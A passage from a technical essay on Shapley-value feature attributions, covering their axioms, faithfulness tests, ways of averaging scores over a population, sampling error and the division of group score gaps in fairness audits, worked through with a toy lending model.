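|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.3331 | 0.4389 | 0.3013 |
| Credit history | 0.1772 | 0.0934 | 0.1313 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.1295 | 0.1130 | 0.1576 |
| Housing | 0.0171 | 0.0115 | 0.0666 |

Credit history comes second under the Shapley value and third under the other two rules. Belahcen and Mussard prefer the stepwise version because an equal split ignores how an interaction builds up as the features change. They support it with a test that turned an image of a "1" into a "7" by changing the highest-ranked pixels first. The stepwise ranking raised the network's probability of "7" fastest. In the credit case, though, each feature is either 0 or 1, so the stepwise scores depend on how the model responds to fractional values that may describe no real applicant.

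Averaging over 144 low-scoring applicants reduced the disagreement. The three rules gave very similar results, with loan amount and loan duration ranked highest. This is encouraging for an auditor who needs only averages, but it comes from one dataset.

### Objections to the axioms

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that the axioms suit models. They object mainly to additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games, because they see little meaning in adding two games. Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity because they think scores should preserve any linear structure in a model. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so its scores should average the trees' scores. This is a good reason to want additivity for a forest, but a weaker one for a model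 that wasn't built by adding parts together.

Redundant features cause trouble even for someone who accepts every axiom. Suppose the lender also records a district code that always matches the postcode, and that the value function treats knowing either one as knowing both, as conditional removal does. The formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for this situation then changes the scores of the applicant with (1,1):

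| Features counted | Income | Postcode | District code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and postcode | 30 | 20 | – | 50 |
| All three | 33.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 50 |

The lender's decisions are the same in both rows. If postcode were a protected characteristic, one audit would attribute 20 points to it and another 8.3, while adding the attributions for its two copies would give 16.7. An auditor has to decide what counts as a separate feature before computing attributions, and the axioms don't specify how to do that.

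Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed one repair, which drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders that place causes before their effects. If the analyst knows that the district code derives from the postcode, the district code then scores zero. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about causes.

An analyst may also mistake the axioms, which constrain the value function, for guarantees about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with a model that returns y² and does not use x. In nearly all of the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. Knowing that either feature is 5 identifies the rare case, so conditional removal gives each feature 11.25 of the 22.5 points to be explained. This violates no axiom, because x does change the value function. But an auditor who expected the null player axiom to give unused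 features zero attribution would wrongly conclude that the model uses x.

Computational shortcuts can also weaken the axioms while preserving the total. DeepSHAP, a fast method for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its scores for the product of three inputs, all moving from 0 to 1, depend on the order of multiplication. The scores are ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and ½, ¼ and ¼ if it starts with the last two. Applying the Shapley value to the network as a whole gives each input ⅓.

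### Other rules that keep the sum

In some recent work, researchers accept that the division is open and look for better ways to make it. *Beyond Shapley Values* describes a family of rules named after the economist John Harsanyi. Each rule gives a feature its solo bonus and then divides every joint bonus among the features involved, in any proportions that add up to one. For the toy lender, where the joint bonus is 20 points, income can receive anything from 20 to 40 points, and postcode receives the rest of the 50 points. This range is much narrower than the sum rule allows, and an auditor could reasonably report the whole range.

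*Beyond Shapley Values* argues that efficiency is the most important axiom for explaining models because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. It holds that the other axioms govern only how an analyst summarises the value function, and that no summary can fix a badly chosen value function. The paper also gives an example where another rule does better than Shapley's. A model adds two independent features and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. When the correlation is 0.8 and the output variance is divided among the features, the Shapley shares are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16. The proportional marginal effects rule gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0, correctly assigning nothing to the unused feature.

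Hiraki and colleagues have a more practical aim, which is to reduce the computation that Shapley values require. Their rule, ESENSC, averages what a feature adds on its own with what the output loses when only that feature is missing. It then shares any remainder equally among the features for which at least one of those effects is nonzero. For n features, this takes only 2n + 2 evaluations of the value function, or 42 for 20 features. On California housing data, its attributions were close to exact SHAP values, and closer than KernelSHAP's.

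ESENSC has a uniqueness theorem too. With n features, where n is at least four, it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, null player, two conditions on how scores respond to interactions, and a limit of 2n + 2 on the number of feature sets whose values can affect the scores. Because of this limit, a feature's score can differ from its effect even when that effect is constant. Suppose three features add 12 points only when all three are present, and a fourth always adds 4, for a total of 16. The Shapley value of each feature is 4. ESENSC scores also sum to 16, but the first three features get 4.5 each and the fourth gets 2.5.

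### Measuring faithfulness

Evidence about which division is most faithful to the model may not settle the choice, because researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Perturbation tests change the inputs and measure how the output changes. A deletion test removes features in order of their scores, and the output should fall quickly if the attribution is good. An insertion test adds them back in the same order. These tests can conflict with the sum rule when features interact. Resetting the applicant's income to low cuts the lender's score for her from 60 to 20, and resetting her postcode cuts it from 60 to 30. These drops of 40 and 30 add up to 70, so no attribution that sums to 50 can match both.

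Another approach compares the attribution with a known right answer. Training a network on data with known patterns doesn't guarantee such an answer, because the network may not use all the patterns. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre of each image, which they had designed to be relevant. They therefore set a network's weights by hand so that it counts pixels of particular colours and reports the most common colour. This design makes every pixel in the coloured patches matter equally.

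Integrated gradients failed the test with a black reference and passed with one that matched the images' dark grey background, although its sum rule holds with either. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often confused those that raised the output with those that lowered it. Attributions can have either fault and still add up to the exact total.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the perturbation tests. They ranked attribution methods by each test and by the known answer, and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

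| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N compares the combined score of a set of pixels with the change in output when the analyst removes them. All three tests did worse when the network behaved as trained networks often do on unfamiliar inputs, because a large change in output might then occur only because the altered image was unusual. The network is artificial and covers only one kind of task, but it shows that a perturbation score may not reflect whether an attribution is correct.

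"Faithful" can also mean that the scores account for the output, and the simplest measure of this is the gap between their sum and the required total. Apart from numerical error, the gap is zero by construction for complete methods, but it is also zero for equal division and for any scores rescaled to match the total. A benchmark that rewards a small gap therefore rates scores of 30 and 20 the same as scores of 0 and 50. Including the gap in an overall benchmark score would favour complete methods without testing how they divide the total.

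### Relaxing the sum

Weiss Haddad and colleagues respond to this weakness by requiring the scores to add up approximately over many parts of the input. Their 2025 method hides random patches of an image and records the model's response to what remains. For each visible part, the "completeness gap" is the difference between that response and the sum of the part's scores. The method adjusts the scores to make the squared gaps small, with extra terms that favour smooth and sparse maps.

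In the lender's model, the gaps cannot all be zero. Income alone adds 20 points, postcode alone adds 10, and both together add 50, so scores that match the first two responses miss the third by 20. With the weights that Weiss Haddad and colleagues use, and without the smoothing terms, the best compromise is 25 for income and 15 for postcode, which add up to 40 rather than 50. KernelSHAP minimises the same kind of gap but requires the gap for both features together to be zero. This gives scores of 30 and 20 and leaves larger gaps for the single features.

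On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the relaxed method scored 51.4 on the difference between the insertion and deletion tests for one network, and integrated gradients scored 32.9. Those tests favour the relaxed method because they hide parts of images much as it does. FunnyBirds is a fairer comparison because it uses artificial birds with removable parts and includes birds with missing parts in the training, so the altered images are familiar to the network. On FunnyBirds, the relaxed method scored 0.78, integrated gradients 0.63, and Grad-CAM, a popular method with no sum rule, 0.72. Good results on these benchmarks evidently don't require an exact sum, but the methods differ in too many other ways for us to tell whether relaxing it caused the improvement.

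### Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

People who review cases may want something different. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Each participant saw a model's risk score, sometimes with an explanation, and decided whether the case was risky. The explanations came from eight versions of the Shapley value that differed in how they treated missing features. All eight used the same display and estimation method, and that method enforces the sum rule.

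None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. Compared with no explanation, conditional removal raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. No standard benchmark measure was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use. Using zero as the reference gave the best results on the deletion test, but participants were much less likely than average to call those explanations clear.

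Since every version satisfied the sum rule, the rule cannot account for the differences between them. The study covers tabular risk models and people who judge one case at a time, so it doesn't directly test people who audit populations. Its finding on confidence is still relevant to them, because an auditor who sees scores that add up exactly may also become more confident without becoming more accurate.

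### When equally good models disagree

So far the model has stayed fixed while the rule for dividing its output changed. The Attribution Impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues holds the rule fixed and changes the model. The three properties of a ranking that it shows to be incompatible have exact definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's importance score for j is larger.
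- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

Here, "complete" refers to ties, not the sum rule. "Faithful" has a narrower meaning than in the tests above. The importance scores are taken as given, so a ranking can be faithful in this sense even if the scores misdescribe the model.

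The theorem's premise is that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce one model in which j scores higher than k and another in which k scores higher than j. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must place one of the two features, say j, first. Because it is stable, it must place j first for every model, including the one that scores k higher. But to be faithful to that model, it must place k first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

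Because the lender's district code is redundant, one model could read the postcode and another the district code, and both would give every applicant the same score. For the applicant with (1,1), the first model's Shapley values against the all-zero reference are 30 for income, 20 for postcode and 0 for district code. The second model's are 30, 0 and 20. Both sets add up to 50, so both satisfy the sum rule despite crediting different features.

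How often the premise holds is an empirical question. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model produces an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. Real features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, are correlated but not interchangeable, so an analyst has to retrain the model to find out whether their order changes. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. The theorem doesn't apply where training always yields the same model, or where the training procedure inherently favors one feature over another.

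Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy, DASH, that leaves some pairs of features unranked. The analyst trains many models with different random seeds, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie where the averages are too close to separate. Caraker and colleagues say that using at least 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%. In the lender's example, averaging the two models gives postcode and district code 10 points each.

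That tie fairly describes what the lender's training procedure tends to produce, but it poorly describes a deployed model that reads only the district code, because it credits the postcode with 10 points that did not come from it. Caraker and colleagues describe DASH as "population-level explanation", meaning a population of models, whereas an auditor of the lender is asking about a population of applicants.

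## Which averages over a population keep the sum

An auditor who computes attributions for the lender's eight applicants gets sixteen, two per person, and wants to summarize them as one figure for each feature. The sum rule holds for each applicant, but it holds for the summary figures only if she combines the attributions in certain ways.

Suppose she multiplies each applicant's score by a weight and adds up the results, with the same weights for income as for postcode. A plain mean of eight applicants does this with weights of 1/8. Write xₖ for applicant k, wₖ for the weight and φᵢ(xₖ) for the score of feature i. Adding the summaries across features gives

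$$\sum_i \sum_k w_k\,\varphi_i(x_k) = \sum_k w_k \sum_i \varphi_i(x_k) = \sum_k w_k\,\bigl[f(x_k) - f(x')\bigr]$$

If each feature's summary is a weighted combination of people's scores, with the same weights for every feature, the summaries add up to the same weighted combination of the outputs, measured from the reference. These linear summaries include the mean for a subgroup (everyone else has a weight of zero), a mean weighted by loan size, and the difference between two groups' means.

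Medians, ranks, squares and absolute values are not linear, so they don't always keep the sum. With the reference (0,0), for example, the median income score is 10 and the median postcode score is 0, but the median of the applicants' totals is 15. To keep the sum for every possible set of scores, a summary T must satisfy T(a + b) = T(a) + T(b) for any two lists of scores a and b. The only continuous functions that do this are weighted sums.

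### Signed means

The simplest linear summary is the signed mean, which averages the scores with their plus or minus signs. The lender's averages against (0,0), 12.5 for income and 6.25 for postcode, are signed means, and they keep the sum.

Unlike a ranking, these figures are in the lender's own points, so an auditor can compare them with the number of points that separates approval from refusal. She can also add the means of related features, such as postcode and district code, to get the mean of their joint score.

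Signed means for subgroups also combine into the overall signed mean. Income's signed mean attribution is 20 in group A and 5 in group B, and because the groups are the same size, the overall mean is halfway between them, at 12.5. If the groups differed in size, the overall mean would weight each group's mean by its number of people. A bank could therefore report signed means for each branch, and a supervisor could combine them without seeing anyone's individual scores, as long as every branch used the same reference.

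### When the population is its own reference

Analysts who use SHAP often take the reference from the data they are explaining. Each applicant's scores then add up to her output minus the population's average output. Those differences average zero across the population, so the features' mean signed scores also add up to zero.

At the lender, take all eight applicants as the reference, and fill in a missing feature with the value of a randomly chosen applicant, whatever the known features are. This is marginal removal. The Shapley values are:

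| Applicant (I, P) | Number | Income | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2 | 16.25 | 15 | 31.25 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 11.25 | −10 | 1.25 |
| (0,1) | 1 | −17.5 | 8.75 | −8.75 |
| (0,0) | 3 | −12.5 | −6.25 | −18.75 |
| Signed mean | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the signed mean is zero for each feature separately, although the sum rule requires only that the means add up to zero. This holds for any model.

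The proof is easiest for conditional removal, which fills in missing features only from people who match the applicant on the known ones. The value function v(S) is then the average output among the people who match her on the features in S. Average v(S) over the whole population, and every matching group contributes its own average once for each of its members, so the result is the overall mean output:

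$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} v_k(S) = \bar f \quad \text{for every set } S$$

Here m is the number of people and f̄ is their mean output. For example, the lender's four high-income applicants average 45 points and the four low-income applicants average 12.5. If each applicant is assigned their group's average, the mean over all eight is 28.75. Grouping by P instead gives averages of 46.67 for the three applicants with P = 1 and 18 for the other five, and the mean over all eight is again 28.75. Since v(S) has the same average over people for every set S, adding a feature to a set changes v by zero on average. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of such changes, so its average over people is also zero.

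Marginal removal needs a different argument, because the average of v(S) can differ from f̄. For instance, it is 27.5 when only income is known. But the average is the same for any set S as for the set of all other features, because the applicant and the person who fills the gaps both range over the same population, so swapping their roles doesn't change the average. A feature's average credit in one order is therefore the negative of its average credit in the reverse order. Income's average credit is −1.25 when it comes first and +1.25 when it comes last. Shapley values weight both orders equally, so the credits average to zero.

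Averaging signed Shapley values over a population can produce what Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, call "uninteresting aggregate Shapley values of zero". A lender that ignored postcode and one that used only postcode would both get a signed mean of zero for that feature.

Signed means become informative again if the reference population differs from the audited one. If the auditor uses last year's applicants as the reference for this year's, the signed means add up to the change in average output. Signed means can also be informative if the output being explained differs from case to case. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) explains the probability that the model gives to each case's actual label. If a model always gives the correct one of two equally common labels a probability of 0.8, the signed means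 add up to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, because a model that used none of the features would average 0.5.

### The mean absolute score

The usual remedy is to take absolute values before averaging. For the eight applicants in the table, the means are then 13.75 for income and 9.69 for postcode. Lundberg and colleagues used this statistic in bar charts to rank the features of their mortality model.

*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) reports that SHAP's developers compared the mean absolute SHAP value with three established measures of global importance and judged it the better estimate. The paper doubts that averaging a feature's influence on individual cases is a reasonable way to measure its importance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee, two of whom introduced SHAP, acknowledge in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance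 Measures* (2020) that using SHAP values this way is heuristic.

Taking absolute values breaks the sum rule. The lender's two figures add up to 23.44, while the applicants' outputs differ from their mean by an average of only 16.25 points. The excess comes from applicants whose scores have opposite signs. Each (1,0) applicant has scores of 11.25 and −10, which add 21.25 to the absolute total even though her output is 1.25 points above average. In general, the mean absolute scores add up to at least the mean absolute change in the output, and the two are equal only if no case has both positive and negative scores.

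The excess can make up the entire sum of the mean absolute scores. Let f = x₁ − x₂, where both features equal 1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half, so the output is always zero. Under marginal removal the scores are x₁ and −x₂, and each feature has a mean absolute score of 1. A bar chart of these means would show two equally important features, even though the model's output never varies across these cases.

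The function responds to each feature, so changing x₁ alone from −1 to 1 would raise the output by 2. But no such case exists in this population, so the chart's bars describe what the model would do with unfamiliar inputs, not any difference between the people being audited. Conditional removal would give both features a score of zero, because knowing either one leaves the expected output at zero.

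The bars also depend on how the analyst groups the features. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) study models that score chatbot answers, using 84 annotated features sorted into blocks such as emotion and politeness. For each case, they add the scores within a block and take the absolute value of the total. Adding first is sound because it preserves the sum, but opposing scores within a block cancel out. If x₁ and x₂ were in one block, its mean absolute score would be 0, whereas two separate blocks would score 1 each.

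Absolute values can also understate a feature's role, because the feature's own effect and its share of an interaction can cancel within a single score. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) discusses the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. If each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the Shapley value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂. When x₂ is −1, the two terms cancel, so the score and its absolute value are both zero, even though changing x₁ from −1 to 1 would lower the output from 0 to −2.

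The mean absolute score of x₁ is therefore 1. The paper suggests taking absolute values of the separate effects first, which would give 2. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a feature raises the output in some feature subsets, lowers it in others, and can end up with a score near zero. A small average is weak grounds for discarding a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that even scores of zero throughout the data are not enough to justify discarding it.

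Some researchers prefer to square the scores, average them and take the square root. *CIMLA* (2023) justifies this with a linear model whose features are independent and have a variance of 1. In that model, a feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, so the root mean square equals the coefficient's absolute value. But this doesn't restore the sum, because both features of x₁ − x₂ still score 1.

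### Dividing the variance exactly

An auditor who wants to know what makes outputs differ across the population can keep an exact sum by using covariance. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together, and a quantity's covariance with itself is its variance. Since the output equals the reference output plus the scores, and a constant has no covariance with anything,

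$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Cov}\Bigl(f(x') + \sum_i \varphi_i,\; f\Bigr) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(\varphi_i, f)$$

Each feature's share is the covariance of its scores with the output. This covariance is linear in the scores, with each case weighted by how far its output lies from the average, so it keeps the sum for the same reason a mean does.

For the eight applicants scored against (0,0), the product of income score and output averages 600. Subtracting the product of their separate averages, 12.5 × 28.75 = 359.4, gives a covariance of 240.6 between income score and output. The same calculation for postcode gives 325 − 179.7 = 145.3. The two covariances add up to 385.9, the variance of the eight outputs, and income accounts for 62% of it. Percentages are easier to report because the variance is in squared points, which mean little to most readers.

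The identity is much older than SHAP. In economics, a household's income is the sum of its earnings, investment income and transfers, just as an output is the sum of its scores. *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components* (Shorrocks, 1982) examined how much each source contributes to inequality. For the variance, the natural rule assigns each source its covariance with total income, but Shorrocks recognised that indefinitely many other rules are possible. Engineers use similar formulas when a simulation's inputs depend on one another, as in *ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2013) and *Uncertainty quantification in neutron and gamma time correlation measurements* (2024).

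Exactness doesn't make the shares unique. They inherit both the rule for dividing each output and the reference:

| Rule | Reference | Income | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (0,0) | 240.6 | 145.3 | 385.9 |
| Shapley value | (1,0) | 173.4 | 212.5 | 385.9 |
| Shapley value | All eight applicants | 237.5 | 148.4 | 385.9 |
| Everything to postcode | (0,0) | 0 | 385.9 | 385.9 |

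With (1,0) as the reference, postcode overtakes income because of the interaction. In a purely additive model, changing the reference would shift all of a feature's scores by the same amount and leave the covariances unchanged.

Shares can also be negative. If f = 2x₁ − x₂ and the two features are always equal, taking the values 1 and −1 equally often, the output's variance is 1 and the shares are 2 and −1. The negative share is correct because x₂ offsets part of the variation that x₁ creates, but a chart of "importance" that runs from −100% to 200% needs explaining. If f = x₁ − x₂ instead, both shares are zero. This is accurate, since the output never varies in this population, but it doesn't show that the model uses both features.

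The variance of a feature's scores can't be negative. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends judging a feature's global relevance by whether this variance is above zero, because a score of zero for one person may only mean that the feature's effect crosses zero at that point. But the features' variances don't add up to the output's variance. With all eight applicants as the reference, they are 194.5 for income and 105.5 for postcode, and their total of 300 is 85.9 less than the output's variance. The difference is twice the covariance between the two features' scores, and the covariance rule gives half of it to each feature.

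Mase and colleagues get non-negative shares and an exact total by squaring earlier, before they apply the Shapley formula. For each person and each set of features, they take the average output of the people who match that person on those features, subtract the population average and square the result. They then apply the Shapley formula to these squared differences, and each feature's average score over the population is exactly its share of the variance. On the lender's data, the shares are 228.7 for income and 157.2 for postcode, which again sum to 385.9.

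### Sampling error

So far the eight applicants have been the entire population. If they are a sample from a larger one, a different sample would give different averages. Checking the sum rule would not reveal this, because any sample's signed means add up exactly to that sample's own average output minus the reference. Group A alone would give averages of 20 and 10, and group B alone 5 and 2.5, and the sum rule would hold exactly for both.

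Rankings can change with the sample too. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations from a bike-sharing dataset and ranked the features of one fixed model by mean absolute SHAP. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with month and working day swapped, appeared in 29.1%.

Their remedy is to report an interval of ranks for each feature. They compare every pair of features with a paired test on the difference between the two absolute scores in each case, and adjust for the number of tests. If one of ten features clearly beats three others and clearly loses to two, its interval runs from third to seventh. With 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true ranks at once, so an auditor can pick out the top features afterwards without invalidating the guarantee.

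The lender's sample is too small to rank income above postcode with confidence. Against the baseline (0,0), income's mean attribution exceeds postcode's by 6.25 points, with a standard error of 3.75. If the two features were equal in the larger population, a lead for income at least this big would appear in about 7% of samples, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

Simultaneous intervals must correct for many comparisons, which *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) argues drastically reduces the power to detect real differences. The mortality model's 79 features give 3,081 pairs to compare. An auditor who cares about only a few features can avoid much of this loss of power by naming them before she sees the data.

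Neuhof and Benjamini assume exact SHAP values, so their intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of cases. But the software usually also samples reference cases and feature subsets. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a credit model that refuses a loan. One SHAP run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest.

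One study compared the effect of redrawing 100 reference cases with the effect of retraining the model across four datasets. Redrawing generally mattered more on the larger datasets and retraining on the smaller ones. The researchers could not fully control which feature subsets the software sampled, so this sampling may account for some of the measured variation between explanations of the same model.

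They also found that the ranking of features could change between runs even when the scores looked stable. If two features score 0.101 and 0.100, a change of 0.002 in one of them barely alters the distance between the runs but can reverse the features' order. Summarising the reference data by cluster centres made repeated runs more alike, but the scores could differ sharply from those based on the full training data, so repeatability is poor evidence that a reference sample is representative.

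Averaging over many people reduces errors that are independent across people, but it doesn't remove an error they share. Everyone scored against the same 100 reference cases shares the error caused by whatever is unusual about those cases. With a single reference case, the lender's signed mean for income would be 12.5 if that case were (0,0) and −11.25 if it were (1,0), however many applicants the auditor scored. She needs to redraw the reference cases to see this error.

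Another weakness of mean absolute scores is that random errors inflate them. Suppose a feature's true score is zero for everybody, but the estimates are 1 or −1 at random. As the number of cases grows, the signed mean tends to zero, but the mean absolute score stays at 1.

### Confidence intervals for averaged SHAP

For one deployed model, with exact scores and a fixed reference, the mean absolute score is an ordinary average, so an ordinary confidence interval works. A valid interval is harder to construct when the goal is to explain the true relationship between the features and the outcome, because the fitted model only estimates that relationship. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) provides intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared scores in this setting.

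Errors in the fitted model pass into the scores and bias their average. A plain average supports a valid interval only if the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the sample size, which is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues cancel the leading part of the bias with two corrections, one for errors in the estimated scores and one for errors in the fitted model. For the mean squared score, the error in the estimated scores then only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), provided the other estimates also meet some conditions.

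This correction relies on smooth functions, and the absolute value has a kink at zero, where many people's scores may lie. So for the mean absolute score they replace |φ| with

$$|\varphi|\,\tanh(\beta|\varphi|)$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, so the replacement is smooth at zero and almost exact further away. With β = 10, a score of 1 stays at 1.00 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.076. As the sample size n grows, β must grow fast enough for the distortion to vanish, but more slowly than √n, or the errors in the estimates would dominate.

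The method also assumes that mixing one person's features with another's gives combinations that could occur in the data. The example x₁ − x₂ violates this, because its two features are always equal but a mixture can pair 1 with −1. The interval describes how the features relate to an outcome such as loan default, and a lender's model may use them quite differently.

### Reporting stability and direction

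Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, build stability into the ranking itself. They resample the data many times, refit the model each time and add up each feature's absolute scores. The ranking score is

$$(1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the feature's total is zero, m is the median of the other totals and s is the standard deviation. A feature with a median of 10 and no zeros would score 50 if the standard deviation were 2, but only 20 if it were 5.

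In a simulation with 1,000 features, 10 of which were informative, a single SHAP run ranked four of the ten in its top 12 and gave the strongest a score of zero. The new score ranked eight of them in the top 12, whether it used 1,000 refits or 10. This makes it useful for finding features that matter in the data, but less useful for auditing a model already in service, since SHAP's zero may have been right for the model in that run.

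*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports other figures beside the mean absolute SHAP score, which it uses to select the top features. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from those features. The table lists each feature's coefficient, with its sign, standard error and confidence interval. It also reports how much of the output's variance the regression reproduces (fidelity) and how much the coefficients change when the cases are resampled.

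They prove that a feature can be important without having an overall direction. If a model's output rises with the square of x₁, and x₁ is symmetric around zero, then large positive and large negative values both raise the output. The feature can then have the largest mean absolute score but a coefficient of zero. A reader who sees only the bar chart might wrongly assume that higher x₁ means higher output.

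For the lender's eight applicants, with features and output on a standardised scale, the coefficients would be 0.69 for income and 0.53 for postcode, with a fidelity of 0.94. Both features raise the score, and the remaining 6% of the variance comes from the interaction, which a linear fit does not capture. The coefficients follow no sum rule. Their confidence intervals do not account for selecting the features on the same data, so an auditor with enough cases would do better to select features on one half of the data and fit the regression on the other.

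## Dividing a gap between groups among features

The lender's scores average 40 in group A and 17.5 in group B, and an auditor will want to know which feature accounts for the 22.5-point gap. Each applicant's attributions sum to their score minus the score at the reference. Averaging within each group and subtracting the averages are linear operations, so they preserve this sum, and the subtraction cancels the reference score. The features' differences in mean attribution therefore add up to exactly the gap in mean score.

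With Shapley values and the reference (0,0), income accounts for two thirds of the gap:

| | Income | Postcode | Sum | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Group B | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Difference | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

If the lender ignored income by setting everyone's to 0, the group means would be 15 and 12.5, and the gap would shrink by 20 points, not by the 15 attributed to income. Setting everyone's postcode to 0 would shrink it by 12.5. These reductions total 32.5, more than the whole gap, because each change also removes the interaction. Income's 15 is the average of the 20 points it adds to the gap after postcode and the 10 it adds before postcode. To find the effect of changing the model, an auditor needs to change it and measure the gap again.

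### Versions of the method

In 2016, a year before SHAP, Datta and colleagues published a measure of each feature's influence on the gap between two groups, defined as the absolute difference between their rates of favourable decisions. They replace one feature at a time with random draws from the population and record the change in the gap. A common rule in US employment uses a ratio instead, expecting a protected group's rate to be at least 80% of the other group's, but ratios are unstable when a system approves few people.

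Under this measure, the features' influences need not add up to the gap. If the auditor applies it to the lender's average scores, randomising income cuts the gap from 22.5 to 5, and randomising postcode cuts it to 13.75. The influences are therefore 17.5 and 8.75, which add up to 26.25, more than the gap of 22.5.

Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, proposed subtracting mean SHAP values in 2020. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in the software's documentation, presents the method. In the same year, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, built the gap into the value function. If a person belongs to group a, which is 0 or 1, and p(a) is that group's share of the population, they replace the model's output with

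$$g_a(x) = f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

Each of the lender's groups is half of the population, so this multiplies a group A applicant's score by 2 and a group B applicant's by −2. The average of the eight results is the gap, 22.5. Begley and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to g and average each feature's Shapley values over the population. These averages add up to the gap exactly.

The two methods give the same attributions if they use the same reference and remove features in the same way. The multiplier is constant for each person, so by linearity a person's Shapley values for g are their values for f times the multiplier. Averaging these over everyone gives the difference between the groups' mean Shapley values for f. The split depends on the reference. With all eight applicants as the reference and marginal removal, both methods assign 15.6 points to income and 6.9 to postcode.

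### What a division can reveal

The SHAP article demonstrates the method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. Sex has no effect on whether they default, so any gap in predicted risk between women and men must come from an error that the simulation introduces. When the simulation under-reports women's income, the model predicts a higher risk for women, and the method attributes the gap to reported income. When it under-reports women's late payments, the gap reverses, and the method attributes it to late payments.

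The method is most useful when two errors offset each other. In one scenario, the simulation under-reports women's job history, which raises their predicted risk. It also under-reports their defaults in the training data, and this error enters the model's predictions through a score for shopping at a particular brand, which is correlated with sex. The average predictions for men and women show no measurable difference, but job history and the shopping score have visible shares with opposite signs. An auditor who measured only the gap would miss both errors, even though women who had not shopped at that brand would get worse credit scores than they should.

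Adding sex as a feature helps to separate the errors. The shopping score's share moves to sex, while job history's share stays the same. This suggests that the shopping score's share came from the training labels and job history's share from the feature itself. But the division cannot distinguish women whose income the data under-report from women who earn less, and better data would fix only the under-reporting.

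This simulation is an easy case because each decision tree in its model uses only one feature. The model's output is therefore a sum of single-feature effects with no interactions, and under marginal removal each feature's share of the gap is the same for every reference. Income and postcode interact in the lender's model, so its auditor cannot expect the shares to stay the same when the reference changes.

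### The Adult experiment

Begley and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer tries to hide a protected feature's role. They trained a model on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's average predicted probability differed by 0.193 between men and women. They then retrained the model with a penalty on the influence of sex, a technique that Dimanov and colleagues had used to make protected features look unimportant.

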